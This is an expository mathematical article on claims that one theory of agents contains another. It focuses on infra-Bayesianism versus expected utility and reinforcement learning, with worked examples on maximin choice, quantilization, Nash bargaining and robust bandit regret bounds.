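# Claims that one theory of agents contains its rivals

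## What it means for one theory of agents to contain another

A theory of agents is a mathematical account of how something that perceives and acts should choose what to do, or of how it will choose if it is good at what it does. Supporters of some of these theories have said that a rival is a special case, a limit, or a part of their own theory. These claims differ a good deal in strength, though their wording overlaps.

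Six theories figure in the comparisons:

- Under expected utility theory, a rational agent picks the option whose utility, averaged over the possible outcomes by their probabilities, is highest.
- Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that improve their behaviour in response to a numerical reward.
- Infra-Bayesianism, the work of Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning agents whose hypotheses are sets of probability distributions (or generalizations of such sets), and which choose by the worst case in the set.
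- Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can exploit them without limit.
- Selection theorems are results about the structure that agents will have if some process selects them for performance across a broad class of environments.
- In active inference, agents perceive and act by minimizing quantities called free energies, and they score plans by one of these, the expected free energy.

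The six theories do not all address the same question. Logical induction concerns belief and does not include actions, and selection theorems predict what agents will be like without prescribing anything.

Much of the interest in joining theories of agents comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Kosoy wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her programme for a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, partly in reply to Nate Soares's complaint that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme helps little. She answered that her programme has many problems that people can work on in parallel, and that the separate directions, if they succeed, will need merging into a unified theory. A theory that really contained its rivals would do some of that merging, since a guarantee proved in it would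 hold for all of them. If the containment is only verbal, it yields no new theorems, and researchers may abandon useful work because they believe another theory already covers it.

### Agents, environments and AIXI

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual set-up, in which an agent and an environment interact in discrete steps. At each one, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far, and the agent's policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action for every history. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number with each observation, called the reward, and tries to collect as much reward as possible.

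An environment is the mirror image of a policy: it gives, for every history and action, a probability for each possible next observation and reward. The two together fix the probability of every history, and so the average reward that the policy will earn. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, use the common discounted form, in which the return from time $t$ is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\,(r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots)$$

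Here $\gamma$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the factor in front keeps the return in that range too. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Expected utility is broader, because a utility function can assign a number to any outcome, including a whole history, and that number need not be a sum of rewards.

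Many results need more structure than this. In a Markov decision process, the environment has states, and the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. The agent sees the state if the process is fully observed, but only a clue to it if the process is partly observed, as in a card game where some cards lie face down.

An agent that does not know its environment can use Bayesian updating. It starts with a weight on each hypothesis (each a complete candidate environment) and shifts weight toward the hypotheses under which its observations were more probable. Suppose a lever pays out nine times in ten under one hypothesis and one time in ten under another, and the agent weights them equally. After a single payout, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A learning problem is realizable if the true environment is among the hypotheses. *The Problem of Social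 Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes the standard result that a Bayesian agent's predictions converge rapidly to the true environment if the hypothesis class contains a good model of it. The guarantee does not hold without such a model. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP that this is the realistic situation, because the world is more complex than any model an agent can hold and because an agent cannot hold a complete model of itself.

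AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, takes these ingredients to their extreme. Its hypotheses are all computable environments. Its starting weights come from Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which, as *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) explains, favours environments with shorter descriptions. Write $w(\nu)$ for the weight on environment $\nu$; the weighted mixture of all of them is

$$\xi = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu$$

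and AIXI is the policy with the highest expected return in $\xi$. No computer can run it. It serves as an ideal: Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report whose authors include Hutter, put "Universal AI", the family to which AIXI belongs, at the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

AIXI is optimal by definition, but only on average over its own prior, which does not make it good in any particular world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Jan Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent firmly expects zero reward forever if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy earns a tolerable reward in the real environment, AIXI never departs from it and so never learns that the expectation is false. Kosoy starts from AIXI and builds her agenda around its faults, including that it cannot be computed,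 that it has no guarantee for individual environments, and that its utility depends only on what it observes.

### Four relations that go by the same name

A fully observed Markov decision process is a special case of a partly observed one. Requiring the observation always to equal the state leaves exactly the fully observed processes, with the same best policies. This is the strongest of the relations. Any theorem about all partly observed processes also holds for the fully observed ones. If no algorithm can solve a task for all fully observed processes, then none can solve it for all partly observed ones.

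Containing a theory only as a limiting case is a looser relation. For example, an agent that looks only at its next reward resembles a discounting agent whose $\gamma$ has shrunk toward 0. Suppose one action pays 0.5 now and nothing afterwards, and another pays nothing now and 1 at every later step. The returns are $0.5(1-\gamma)$ and $\gamma$, so the discounting agent takes the immediate payment, as the short-sighted agent would, whenever $\gamma$ is below one third. If the immediate payment is only 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.0099. No single positive value of $\gamma$ reproduces the short-sighted agent in every problem. The two agents match only in the limit, and even then not at ties. When two actions pay the same now, the discounting agent still chooses between them by their later rewards, while the short-sighted agent is indifferent.

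Recasting means writing one theory's problem in another theory's notation. For example, engineers often describe a control problem as keeping a cost low. If costs lie between 0 and 1, setting the reward to 1 minus the cost turns every such problem into a reward maximization problem with the same best policies. Recasting does not always preserve the best policies, and authors do not always distinguish it from the stronger claim that one theory is a special case of another. In one sentence of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy writes both that infra-Bayesianism can be "mathematically recast in VNM form", as a game against an adversary named Murphy, and that two further decision rules are "special cases of infra-Bayesianism". VNM stands for von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of modern expected utility theory.

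A common heading only labels results that people proved separately. Kim and Lee, for example, apply the term "universal agent" both to AIXI and to their own agent, AIQI, which predicts its future returns directly and has no model of the environment. They prove that, under suitable conditions, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in the true environment. AIXI lacks that property for small margins, as does every agent that never randomizes. AIXI has a different property, called self-optimization, which AIQI need not have. Readers who know only that an agent is called universal therefore still have to look up which theorems apply to it.

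### Why recasting alone is cheap

Expected utility theory can represent any agent as maximizing expected utility. If we assign utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy and 0 to every other history, that policy maximizes expected utility. Shah gives a version of this construction in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* and notes that others had given it before him.

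Before switching on a robot, its builder flips a coin a hundred times and stores the results. At each step the robot reads the next stored flip and turns left for heads or right for tails, whatever its camera shows. If the first three flips are heads, tails, tails, the robot turns left, right, right. We can assign utility 1 to that sequence and 0 to the other seven possible sequences of three turns. The robot produces the sequence with certainty in every environment and under every prior, so its expected utility is 1, and no policy can score higher. The same construction works for all hundred turns. In the terms of expected utility theory, the robot is therefore a perfectly rational agent.

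But this utility function adds no information about the robot. Extending it to a fourth turn requires looking up the fourth flip, so it only restates the recording. It cannot predict any turn that is not already in the recording, or whether the robot will roll off the table. If the builder flips the coins again, the new robot gets a new utility function and also counts as rational. The problem is worse if a live coin decides each turn, because the robot might then produce any sequence of left and right turns. Every sequence therefore gets utility 1, and every policy of turning left or right is optimal.

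In Shah's version, the agent receives a reward of 1 at each step where it acts as the policy would. That works if the interaction never ends. But if the third turn sends the robot over the edge and ends the episode, a robot maximising its total reward would disobey the recording once, lose one unit and go on to collect the remaining 97. Scoring the history as a whole prevents this. Leike and colleagues score histories in a similar way when they argue that a suitable reward function for aligned behaviour must exist. They take the set of all histories that count as aligned, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to that set. They call the example trivial and move on to the hard question of whether a system could represent such a reward and learn it from a reasonable amount of data.

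The trick works because utility can be attached to anything, and the claim gains content when this freedom is restricted. Suppose the robot is in a Markov decision process with a single state, where the reward can depend only on the state and the current action. If one turn has a higher reward than the other, the best policy always takes that turn. The recorded sequence is optimal only if both turns have the same reward, but then every other sequence is optimal too, so no reward of this kind singles out the robot's behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows more generally that, for each of three ways of specifying a task in a finite process (a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories), there are tasks that no such reward can express. The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* uses another restriction, placing value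 only on the final state and not on earlier steps, and notes that its result depends on this.

Researchers also disagree about how much behaviour can reveal even under restrictions. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that one cannot uniquely split a policy into a reward function and a planning method, because a different planner paired with a different reward can yield the same actions. Kosoy reads them as arguing that we cannot infer an agent's utility function from behaviour alone, and she argues that we can. Both sides accept that the unrestricted construction is empty.

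### Five questions to ask of any such claim

The robot passes one natural test of containment, since its choices come through the translation intact, and fails others. Five questions separate the cases:

1. Did anyone write the map down?
2. Does the map exist before anyone states the decision problem?
3. Does it preserve choices?
4. Does it carry theorems across?
5. Does the larger theory rule anything out?

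Readers can check a claim that one theory contains another only if the map between them is written down. A remark that one theory "can be seen as" another may be a sound conjecture, and may be proved years later, but until then readers cannot tell which of the four relations the author meant.

The timing of the map matters because a translator who sees the answer first can always make the translation fit. A map may use the description of a problem, as the rule "reward equals 1 minus cost" does, and that rule is the same for every control problem. The robot's utility function needs the policy as an input, so the recipe can't be applied to a problem until somebody has solved it by other means.

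A translation between theories can be explicit and work for every case, yet still change what the agent does. Suppose an agent knows only that an event's probability is between 0.3 and 0.45, and judges bets by the worst case. One translation into ordinary probability replaces the interval with its midpoint, 0.375. A ticket costs 0.35 and pays 1 if the event occurs. An agent using the midpoint buys it, expecting a gain of 0.025. The original agent declines, because at a probability of 0.3 it would expect to lose 0.05.

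Theorems are harder to translate between theories than choices are, and they are what a researcher hopes to gain from a merger. A theorem's assumptions must still hold after the translation; a convergence result for realizable problems is no help if the translated problem is not realizable. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a subtler failure. An agent might care how many people suffer from malaria, a number it never observes. For a fixed prior, replacing its utility function with the expected value of that utility given what it does observe leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so its choices are preserved. But Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in each particular world, and such a guarantee about the substitute does not yield one about malaria, because the substitute averages over many possible worlds that look alike to the agent.

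Asking what the larger theory excludes helps identify theories that contain everything only because they forbid nothing. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that coherence arguments, which connect unexploitable choices with expected utility, "do not exclude any behavior", since for any history, some utility function ranks it highest. A permissive framework can still be useful as a common language. The general reinforcement learning framework in which Hutter defined AIXI allows nearly any environment, but its theorems are informative because each one specifies a reward, a class of environments and a standard of performance. Without any of these, a merger only translates the rival theory into the framework's terms and adds no new knowledge about it.

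## Infra-Bayesianism and expected utility, each written in terms of the other

Ordinary expected utility is the special case of infra-Bayesianism in which the set of probability distributions has only one member. Kosoy also recasts an infra-Bayesian choice as a game against Murphy with ordinary expected utilities as payoffs, but this does not make infra-Bayesianism a special case of expected utility.

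### Sets of probabilities and the worst case

Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduces the subject with a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. People price four tickets, one for each urn and colour, that each pay $100 if a ball drawn from that urn has that colour. They usually value red and black equally within each urn, but value both tickets on the second urn below those on the first. No prior probability explains this. If the chance of drawing red from the second urn is $q$, its two tickets are worth $100q$ and $100(1-q)$. These add up to 100, so they cannot both be below 50, the value of each ticket on the first urn.

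A credal set can explain it. This is a closed convex set of probability distributions: it contains every mixture of its members, and it includes its own boundary. Write $\kappa$ for the credal set, $b$ for the unknown state of the world and $r(a,b)$ for the reward of action $a$ in that state. The agent chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_{\nu\in\kappa} \mathbb{E}_{b\sim\nu}[r(a,b)]$$

This is the maximin rule. For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then takes the action for which this value is highest. Requiring the set to be closed and convex does not change the agent's choices, because adding the missing mixtures and boundary points leaves every worst case the same. If the chance of red in the second urn can be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the red and black tickets are each worth 25 to a maximin agent, which fits the pattern Ellsberg described.

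The rule still excludes some behaviour. The worst-case values of the two tickets can add up to less than 100 but never to more, so someone who would pay 60 for each is not a maximin agent with any credal set.

These ideas are much older than infra-Bayesianism. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in the 1970s that a rational person's state of belief may be a set of probability distributions. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms that characterize maximin choice over a set of priors. Peter Walley's 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*, treated the field systematically. Kosoy and Appel built a theory of learning agents on this work.

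Bayesian expected utility is the case where the credal set has exactly one member. The minimum is then taken over a single value, so the agent maximizes expected reward. Kosoy treats the first urn this way, as the one-point interval from ½ to ½. Restricting credal sets to one member leaves exactly the Bayesian priors and choices, including ties. The restriction is the same for every decision problem, so Bayesian expected utility is a special case in the strict sense.

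### Murphy as an opponent in an ordinary game

Kosoy defends expected utility and does not present infra-Bayesianism as a refutation of it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she lists the reliance on expected utility as a "nonproblem" and calls it a productive assumption. She regards coherence theorems as evidence for it, since a few natural assumptions lead to a fairly narrow mathematical object, and she thinks that people who attack the assumptions one by one are asking for a watertight proof that nobody should expect. She gives more weight to the work that expected utility supports, including control theory, game theory and reinforcement learning. She thinks a useful objection would offer a demonstrably better alternative or name a concrete problem that expected utility cannot handle.

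She is also unmoved by experiments in which people behave irrationally. She suspects that many would not replicate, and she points out that people usually change their behaviour once they learn it was irrational. The second reply is weaker against Ellsberg's urn experiment, because Ellsberg reported that some people stood by their choices after thinking about the conflict with the axioms.

Kosoy accepts that some departures from strict expected utility, such as infra-Bayesianism, have been useful. But she argues that expected utility theory keeps its value even there, because an infra-Bayesian choice has the form of a zero-sum game between the agent and an opponent called Murphy. The agent picks an action, and Murphy picks a distribution from the credal set. The agent's payoff is its expected utility under that distribution, and Murphy's payoff is the negative of this. *Introduction To The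 Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Vanessa (Kosoy), defines Murphy as whatever force picks the worst-case environment. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) identifies Diffractor as Appel.

The agent's best strategy in this game is its maximin choice, so the translation preserves choices. It works the same way for every problem, but it changes the interpretation. Kosoy notes in her thesis that an opponent in a game is an actual agent or algorithm, while Murphy only represents the agent's aversion to uncertainty it cannot quantify. If the world is not hostile, the agent will do better than its worst case.

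The game still has two players, however, and a single agent with a single prior cannot always make the same choices as the maximin agent. Suppose a ball is red with a chance $p$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and is otherwise black. In one decision problem, the agent chooses between a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is red and a sure 40. In a separate problem, it chooses between a ticket that pays 100 if the ball is black and a sure 40. Each ticket has a worst-case expected payoff of 25, so the maximin agent takes the 40 both times. A Bayesian turns down the red ticket only if $p$ is at most 0.4 and the black ticket only if $p$ is at least 0.6. No single $p$ satisfies both conditions.

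In the game, Murphy plays $p=0.25$ against the red ticket and $p=0.75$ against the black one. A Bayesian who used Murphy's move as a prior would make the same choices as the maximin agent, but would need a new prior for each problem. More generally, the minimax theorem implies that if the agent can randomize and there are finitely many actions and states, the credal set contains a least favourable distribution under which the maximin choice is also a best Bayesian choice. Lecture slides from SIPTA, a society for research on imprecise probability, present a related theorem that Abraham Wald proved in 1939. It concerns admissible strategies, meaning those for which no other strategy does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. A Bayesian analysis can recover all of them, but only by varying the prior over all possible distributions.

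So each maximin decision has a Bayesian explanation, but the prior in that explanation depends on the payoffs as well as on the agent's beliefs. An observer who sees the agent refuse the red ticket, and concludes that $p$ is at most 0.4, will wrongly predict that the agent accepts the black ticket, which would then be worth at least 60.

Even within one problem, the prior can fail to capture some of the agent's preferences. Suppose the agent can take either ticket for free. Each guarantees an expected payoff of 25. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected payoff is 50 whatever $p$ is, so it strictly prefers to toss the coin. The least favourable prior is $p=0.5$, under which the red ticket, the black ticket and the coin toss are all worth 50, so a Bayesian with that prior is indifferent between them.

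### Why infradistributions include constants

The two refusals above belong to separate problems. Now suppose that a fair coin, unconnected with the ball, decides which of the two tickets the agent will be offered, and that the agent chooses a complete policy beforehand. It has four options:

| Policy | Expected payoff | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse either ticket | 40 | 40 |
| Accept only the red ticket | $50p + 20$ | 32.5 |
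| Accept only the black ticket | $50(1-p) + 20$ | 32.5 |
| Accept either ticket | $50p + 50(1-p)$ | 50 |

The best plan is to accept whichever ticket comes up. But if the agent applies the maximin rule again once the coin has landed and it is offered the red ticket, it will compare 25 with 40 and refuse. It would then be abandoning its plan without having learned anything about the ball.

Diffractor and Vanessa found the same trouble in a coin problem. They fix it by having the agent remember, for each distribution in the set, how much expected utility its policy gets in the branches that did not happen. If the agent would have accepted the black ticket, that branch contributes $50(1-p)$. Accepting the red ticket then scores $50p + 50(1-p)$, which is 50 for every $p$. Refusing it scores $20 + 50(1-p)$, which falls to 32.5 when $p$ is 0.75. The agent accepts, as it had planned. The drawback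 is that the agent cannot update on what it sees without also knowing what it would have done had it seen something else.

An infradistribution has room for this extra information. Its members are pairs $(m,b)$, where $m$ is a measure (like a probability distribution, except that its total weight need not be 1) and $b$ is a constant. The value of a payoff function $f$ is

$$E(f) = \min_{(m,b)}\,\bigl(m(f) + b\bigr)$$

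In the example, after the red offer, each measure has a total weight of ½, which is the chance of that offer, and the constant is $50(1-p)$. A final rescaling gives a sure payoff of 0 the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 the value 1. A credal set is an infradistribution in which every total weight is 1 and every constant is 0. Infradistributions therefore generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions, as stated in the *infra-Bayesianism* entry on nLab, an online mathematics wiki. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses only credal sets for most of the theory and introduces more general objects for Newcomb problems, where the environment responds to a prediction of the agent's policy.

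An equivalent description uses no pairs. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism as replacing the usual expectation with a non-linear concave one. An ordinary expectation is linear, so two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. For the credal set above, the red and black tickets are worth 25 each, but the two together are worth 100 because one of them is certain to pay. Kosoy also writes that the update rule is equivalent to one Gilboa and Schmeidler described earlier, although she and Appel express it in different mathematical language.

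The coin also changes the Bayesian translation. A single prior, $p=0.5$, now explains the whole plan, since it makes either ticket worth 50. But the agent knows no more about the ball than it did when it refused both tickets in separate problems.

### Quantilization as a worst case over utility functions

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization as a way to limit the damage from a faulty utility function. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as one that imitates what people do. It then samples from the top few per cent of that distribution, as ranked by its utility function, rather than taking the best action. Kosoy called quantilization and Nash bargaining special cases of infra-Bayesianism, and promised an article by Appel that would explain why. The article is very probably Appel's *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* (2023), which followed within weeks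 and covers both.

Appel moves the uncertainty from the world to the goal. He defines an infrafunction, in which Murphy chooses among utility functions rather than among probability measures, as in an infradistribution. The agent picks the lottery over actions with the highest worst-case expected utility. His main theorem gives a one-to-one correspondence between suitable sets of utility functions and concave scoring rules for lotteries.

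For quantilization, let $\nu$ be the trusted distribution, $U$ the utility function that the agent has and $V$ the true one. The agent knows only that $U$ and $V$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on average over actions drawn from $\nu$. The worst-case score of a lottery $\mu$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[U] - \varepsilon \max_a \frac{\mu(a)}{\nu(a)}$$

The subtracted term is large if the lottery makes any action much more probable than it was under $\nu$.

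Take ten actions that are equally likely under $\nu$, with scores from 1 to 10, and let $\varepsilon$ be 0.5. An average error of 0.5 over ten actions gives Murphy a total of 5 points to deduct. If the agent always takes the best action, Murphy deducts all 5 from it. If the agent samples evenly from several actions, the deduction hurts only when the affected action comes up:

| Agent samples evenly from | Average score | Expected deduction | Guaranteed |
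|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Top 2 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Top 3 | 9 | 1.67 | 7.33 |
| Top 4 | 8.5 | 1.25 | 7.25 |
| All 10 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 5 |

Sampling from the top three is best, and uneven sampling does no better. The maximin agent therefore behaves as a quantilizer set to the top 30 per cent.

The match depends on $\varepsilon$. If the best action's score rises from 10 to 100, a 30 per cent quantilizer still samples from the same three actions, because it uses only the ranking. The maximin agent with $\varepsilon=0.5$ now takes the best action every time, which guarantees it 95. To make it sample from the top three again, $\varepsilon$ has to rise to about 9.5. Appel allows for this by saying that quantilization corresponds to such a set "for some" $\varepsilon$. Each quantilizer in each problem has a matching infrafunction, but no single set of utility functions works for every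 problem.

Appel attributes the result for quantilizers to Taylor and Kosoy. He adds a family of related rules by measuring the gap between $U$ and $V$ in other ways. If he uses the average squared difference, for example, the agent still ignores actions that score below some threshold, but favours each action above it in proportion to how far its score exceeds the threshold. If he limits the largest difference instead, the agent takes the best action that $\nu$ allows. In the companion post, *Infrafunctions Proofs*, he derives the worst-case score in full but establishes the form of the best lottery only to "a physics level of rigor".

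Appel starts from the fact that an expected utility maximizer will randomize only among actions that are already optimal, so it never has a reason to prefer a lottery to the best action in it. If it found itself quantilizing, it would want to rewrite itself. Appel proves that an agent with an infrafunction has no such incentive, provided that it takes unrealized branches into account when updating the infrafunction, as is also necessary when updating infradistributions. One commenter on the article objected that this result depends mostly on the bound on average error. The commenter argued that an ordinary quantilizer is also stable given that bound, and that the bound is hard to establish without running the trusted distribution often enough to sample its most dangerous actions.

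### Nash bargaining

John Nash's solution to a bargaining problem is the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If two parties have positive gains $u_1$ and $u_2$, maximizing $u_1u_2$ is the same as maximizing their geometric mean, $\sqrt{u_1u_2}$, which can be written as a worst case.

Let Murphy choose two positive weights with $w_1w_2=1$, and score the outcome as $(w_1u_1+w_2u_2)/2$. An arithmetic mean is never less than the geometric mean of the same two numbers, so

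$$\frac{w_1u_1+w_2u_2}{2} \;\ge\; \sqrt{w_1u_1\,w_2u_2} \;=\; \sqrt{u_1u_2}$$

The two sides are equal when $w_1u_1=w_2u_2$, which Murphy can always achieve by setting $w_1=\sqrt{u_2/u_1}$ and $w_2=\sqrt{u_1/u_2}$. The lowest score Murphy can force is therefore the geometric mean.

Suppose one outcome gives the parties 4 each and another gives them 9 and 1. With equal weights, $(9,1)$ scores 5 and $(4,4)$ scores 4. Murphy can lower the score of $(9,1)$ to 3 by setting the weights to 1/3 and 3, but can't lower the score of $(4,4)$ below the 4 it gets when both weights are 1. The agent therefore chooses $(4,4)$, as Nash's rule does. If the parties can also agree on a lottery, they do better still with a 4/15 chance of $(9,1)$ and an 11/15 chance of $(4,4)$. Their expected gains are then about 5.33 and 3.2, with a geometric mean of about 4.13. No expected utility maximizer would rank that lottery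 above both of its components.

Appel proves more generally that the geometric mean of any distribution over non-negative utility functions is an infrafunction, but says he does not know which utility functions the corresponding set contains. For two equally weighted parties, the calculation above shows that the weighted averages with $w_1w_2=1$ form a set that works. A commenter on the article pointed out that the infrafunction holds more information than Nash's solution, because it ranks every lottery instead of identifying only the best one.

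Whether bargaining needs more than credal sets depends on what counts as the unknown state. Suppose there are two states, one for each party, and the payoff in each state is that party's gain. A credal set then consists of pairs of weights that add up to 1, so raising both gains by 3 must raise the value by exactly 3. The geometric mean rises by more than that, from 3 for $(9,1)$ to about 6.93 for $(12,4)$, so no credal set over the two parties can produce it, though measures with other total weights can. For $(9,1)$, Murphy's weights on the two gains, after the division by 2, are 1/6 and 3/2, which add up to 5/3. The weights also grow without limit as one party's gain approaches zero, so a version of the theory that caps them would have to exclude outcomes near that point.

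Credal sets are enough if the unknown state is the pair $(w_1,w_2)$. The agent then knows nothing about which pair is correct, and its credal set contains every distribution over pairs. Quantilization fits in the same way, with the true utility function as the unknown state. This is a legitimate use of the maximin rule, but somebody has to choose the list of states with the desired answer in mind. Kosoy's claim that both rules are special cases therefore holds in a looser sense than the claim about Bayesian priors, where the same restriction works for every problem.

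### Which theory is more general

Two theories can each be expressed in terms of the other even if one is more general. Every whole number is a fraction, and every fraction can be written as a pair of whole numbers, but some fractions are not whole numbers. Expected utility and infra-Bayesianism are related in a similar way. A Bayesian agent is an infra-Bayesian agent whose credal set contains a single probability distribution. Describing an infra-Bayesian agent in terms of expected utility requires adding a second player or changing the prior from problem to problem.

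If the agent's beliefs must stay fixed while its decision problems vary, infra-Bayesianism is strictly more general than expected utility, as the two refused tickets show. If the prior may change with every problem, expected utility can account for the same choices but can no longer predict the next one. The same would be true of infra-Bayesianism if the agent could pick a new credal set for every problem, so the comparison has to hold both theories to the same standard.

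Some theorems, but not all, carry over in each direction. The minimax theorem from game theory applies directly to the game against Murphy. Results about a Bayesian agent that keeps one prior throughout its life do not transfer by way of this game, because the prior that imitates a maximin agent depends on the payoffs.

Greater generality does not make the maximin rule better advice. If the chance of red is really 0.7, the agent that refuses the red ticket gives up 30 on average, while a Bayesian with a prior of 0.5 would have accepted it. Kosoy and Appel accept such losses in exchange for guarantees that can hold even when no hypothesis describes the environment completely.

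## Infra-Bayesian learning theory and reinforcement learning

Infra-Bayesian learning theory contains several ordinary learning problems as special cases, including linear bandits, episodic reinforcement learning and repeated zero-sum games. In the main cases, its regret bounds grow with time at the usual rate, but some are looser in other respects and few have a fast algorithm. But the theory also provides a guarantee for nonrealizable problems, in which the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses.

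### Guarantees from partial descriptions

The usual remedy for nonrealizability is agnostic learning, which assumes nothing about the environment and asks the agent to do about as well as the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, review its difficulties. In reinforcement learning, an agnostic learner usually needs an infeasible amount of data. Even in simpler problems without states, there are impossibility results for infinite classes of strategies, and the regret for a finite class grows with the square root of its size.

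An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the environment undescribed. A household robot might have good probabilities for how a cup moves when pushed, but only a set of possible distributions for what the people in the room will do. Write $M(a)$ for the credal set of outcome distributions that hypothesis $M$ allows after action $a$. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution lies in this set in every round. Within the set, the distribution may change from round to round and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The guaranteed value of an action, $f^M(a)$, is its worst-case expected reward over $M(a)$, and the regret of a policy over $T$ rounds is

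$$\mathrm{REG}(M,T)=\max_{\theta}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

where $\theta$ ranges over all environments of which $M$ is true. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least the best guaranteed value, apart from a gap that shrinks to nothing.

Suppose one hypothesis is that slot machine A pays at least 0.6 on average in every round, and another is that machine B pays at least 0.7. Neither hypothesis limits what the other machine pays. If both are true, the agent eventually averages at least 0.7, because the guarantee holds for every true hypothesis in the class. If B actually pays 0.8 but no hypothesis has a lower bound above 0.7 for it, the agent isn't guaranteed the extra 0.1.

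This guarantee is weaker than one might hope for from a solution to nonrealizability. Vague hypotheses guarantee little, so someone still has to supply hypotheses that are both true and useful. The standard is also lower than in the theory of adversarial bandits, where an opponent can change the rewards at will and the agent must compete with the best fixed action in hindsight. In her thesis, Kosoy accepts this lower standard in exchange for weaker assumptions. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that the higher standard is unattainable in reinforcement learning. They cite a theorem by Yi Tian and colleagues, who constructed problems in which regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

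When there are only a few actions, the agent can meet the higher, adversarial standard of competing with the best fixed action. That action always earns at least its guaranteed value, so an algorithm that competes with it also meets the infra-Bayesian standard. Kosoy and Pathak therefore handle problems with finitely many actions by running Exp3, a standard adversarial algorithm. The new theory is needed when there are too many actions to try one by one.

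### Robust bandits

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and collects a reward each time. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution. Kosoy replaces that distribution with a credal set over outcomes. These outcomes can include more information than the reward. Her thesis calls these problems imprecise bandits, and the later papers call them robust bandits.

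One of her examples is a city with three roads. The first runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, the second runs from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and the third crosses both. Each day an algorithm sets how long the lights at the two crossings stay red and green, then observes the traffic. The average number of trips on the third road and the average combined number of trips to the beach and the cinema are constant but unknown. How people divide their trips between the beach and the cinema may depend on the weather, the films showing or the lights themselves. A hypothesis therefore gives values for the two averages but leaves this division open.

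A stochastic bandit cannot represent the changing division of drivers between the crossings. Adversarial methods for infinitely many arms need the reward to vary regularly with the arm, but drivers may change their habits abruptly once a red light lasts too long. In the worst case of the robust version, every driver from the neighbourhood goes to the crossing with the longer wait. The agent competes with the light settings that minimise total waiting in that case.

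Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that it has not yet ruled out. It picks the one with the highest guaranteed value and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set. If the outcomes fit the hypothesis, the agent earns at least the guaranteed value, which is no lower than that of the true hypothesis. If they do not fit, the agent discards the hypothesis. Over $N$ rounds, with suitable settings, the regret is

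$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{R\,D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}}{S}\sqrt N + D_Z^2\,C\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Growth with $\sqrt N$ means that the average loss per round falls tenfold when the agent plays a hundred times as long. The number of arms does not appear, because the agent only ever plays arms that are best under some hypothesis. Kosoy also proves lower bounds, which show that some of the parameters are unavoidable in a bound of this kind:

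| Parameter | Meaning | How strongly regret must depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| $D_Z$ | Dimension of the space of hypotheses | At least in proportion |
| $D_W$ | Number of independent equations a hypothesis imposes on the mean outcome | Unknown |
| $R$ | Size of the largest hypothesis, in a norm suited to the problem | At least as $R^{1/3}$ |
| $S$ | Sine of the angle at which a hypothesis cuts the edge of the outcome set | Faster than any power of $1/S$ below ½ |
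| $C$ | Range of the reward | Not studied separately |

The role of $S$ is easiest to see when the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and each hypothesis restricts the mean outcome to a straight line across it. A line through the centre has a half-length of 1 inside the disc, and shifting the line sideways by 0.0009 shortens that half-length by less than a millionth. A line at distance 0.999 from the centre has a half-length of about 0.045, and the same shift outwards reduces it to about 0.014. Near the edge, a tiny error in the hypothesis therefore greatly changes both the allowed outcomes and the guaranteed value.

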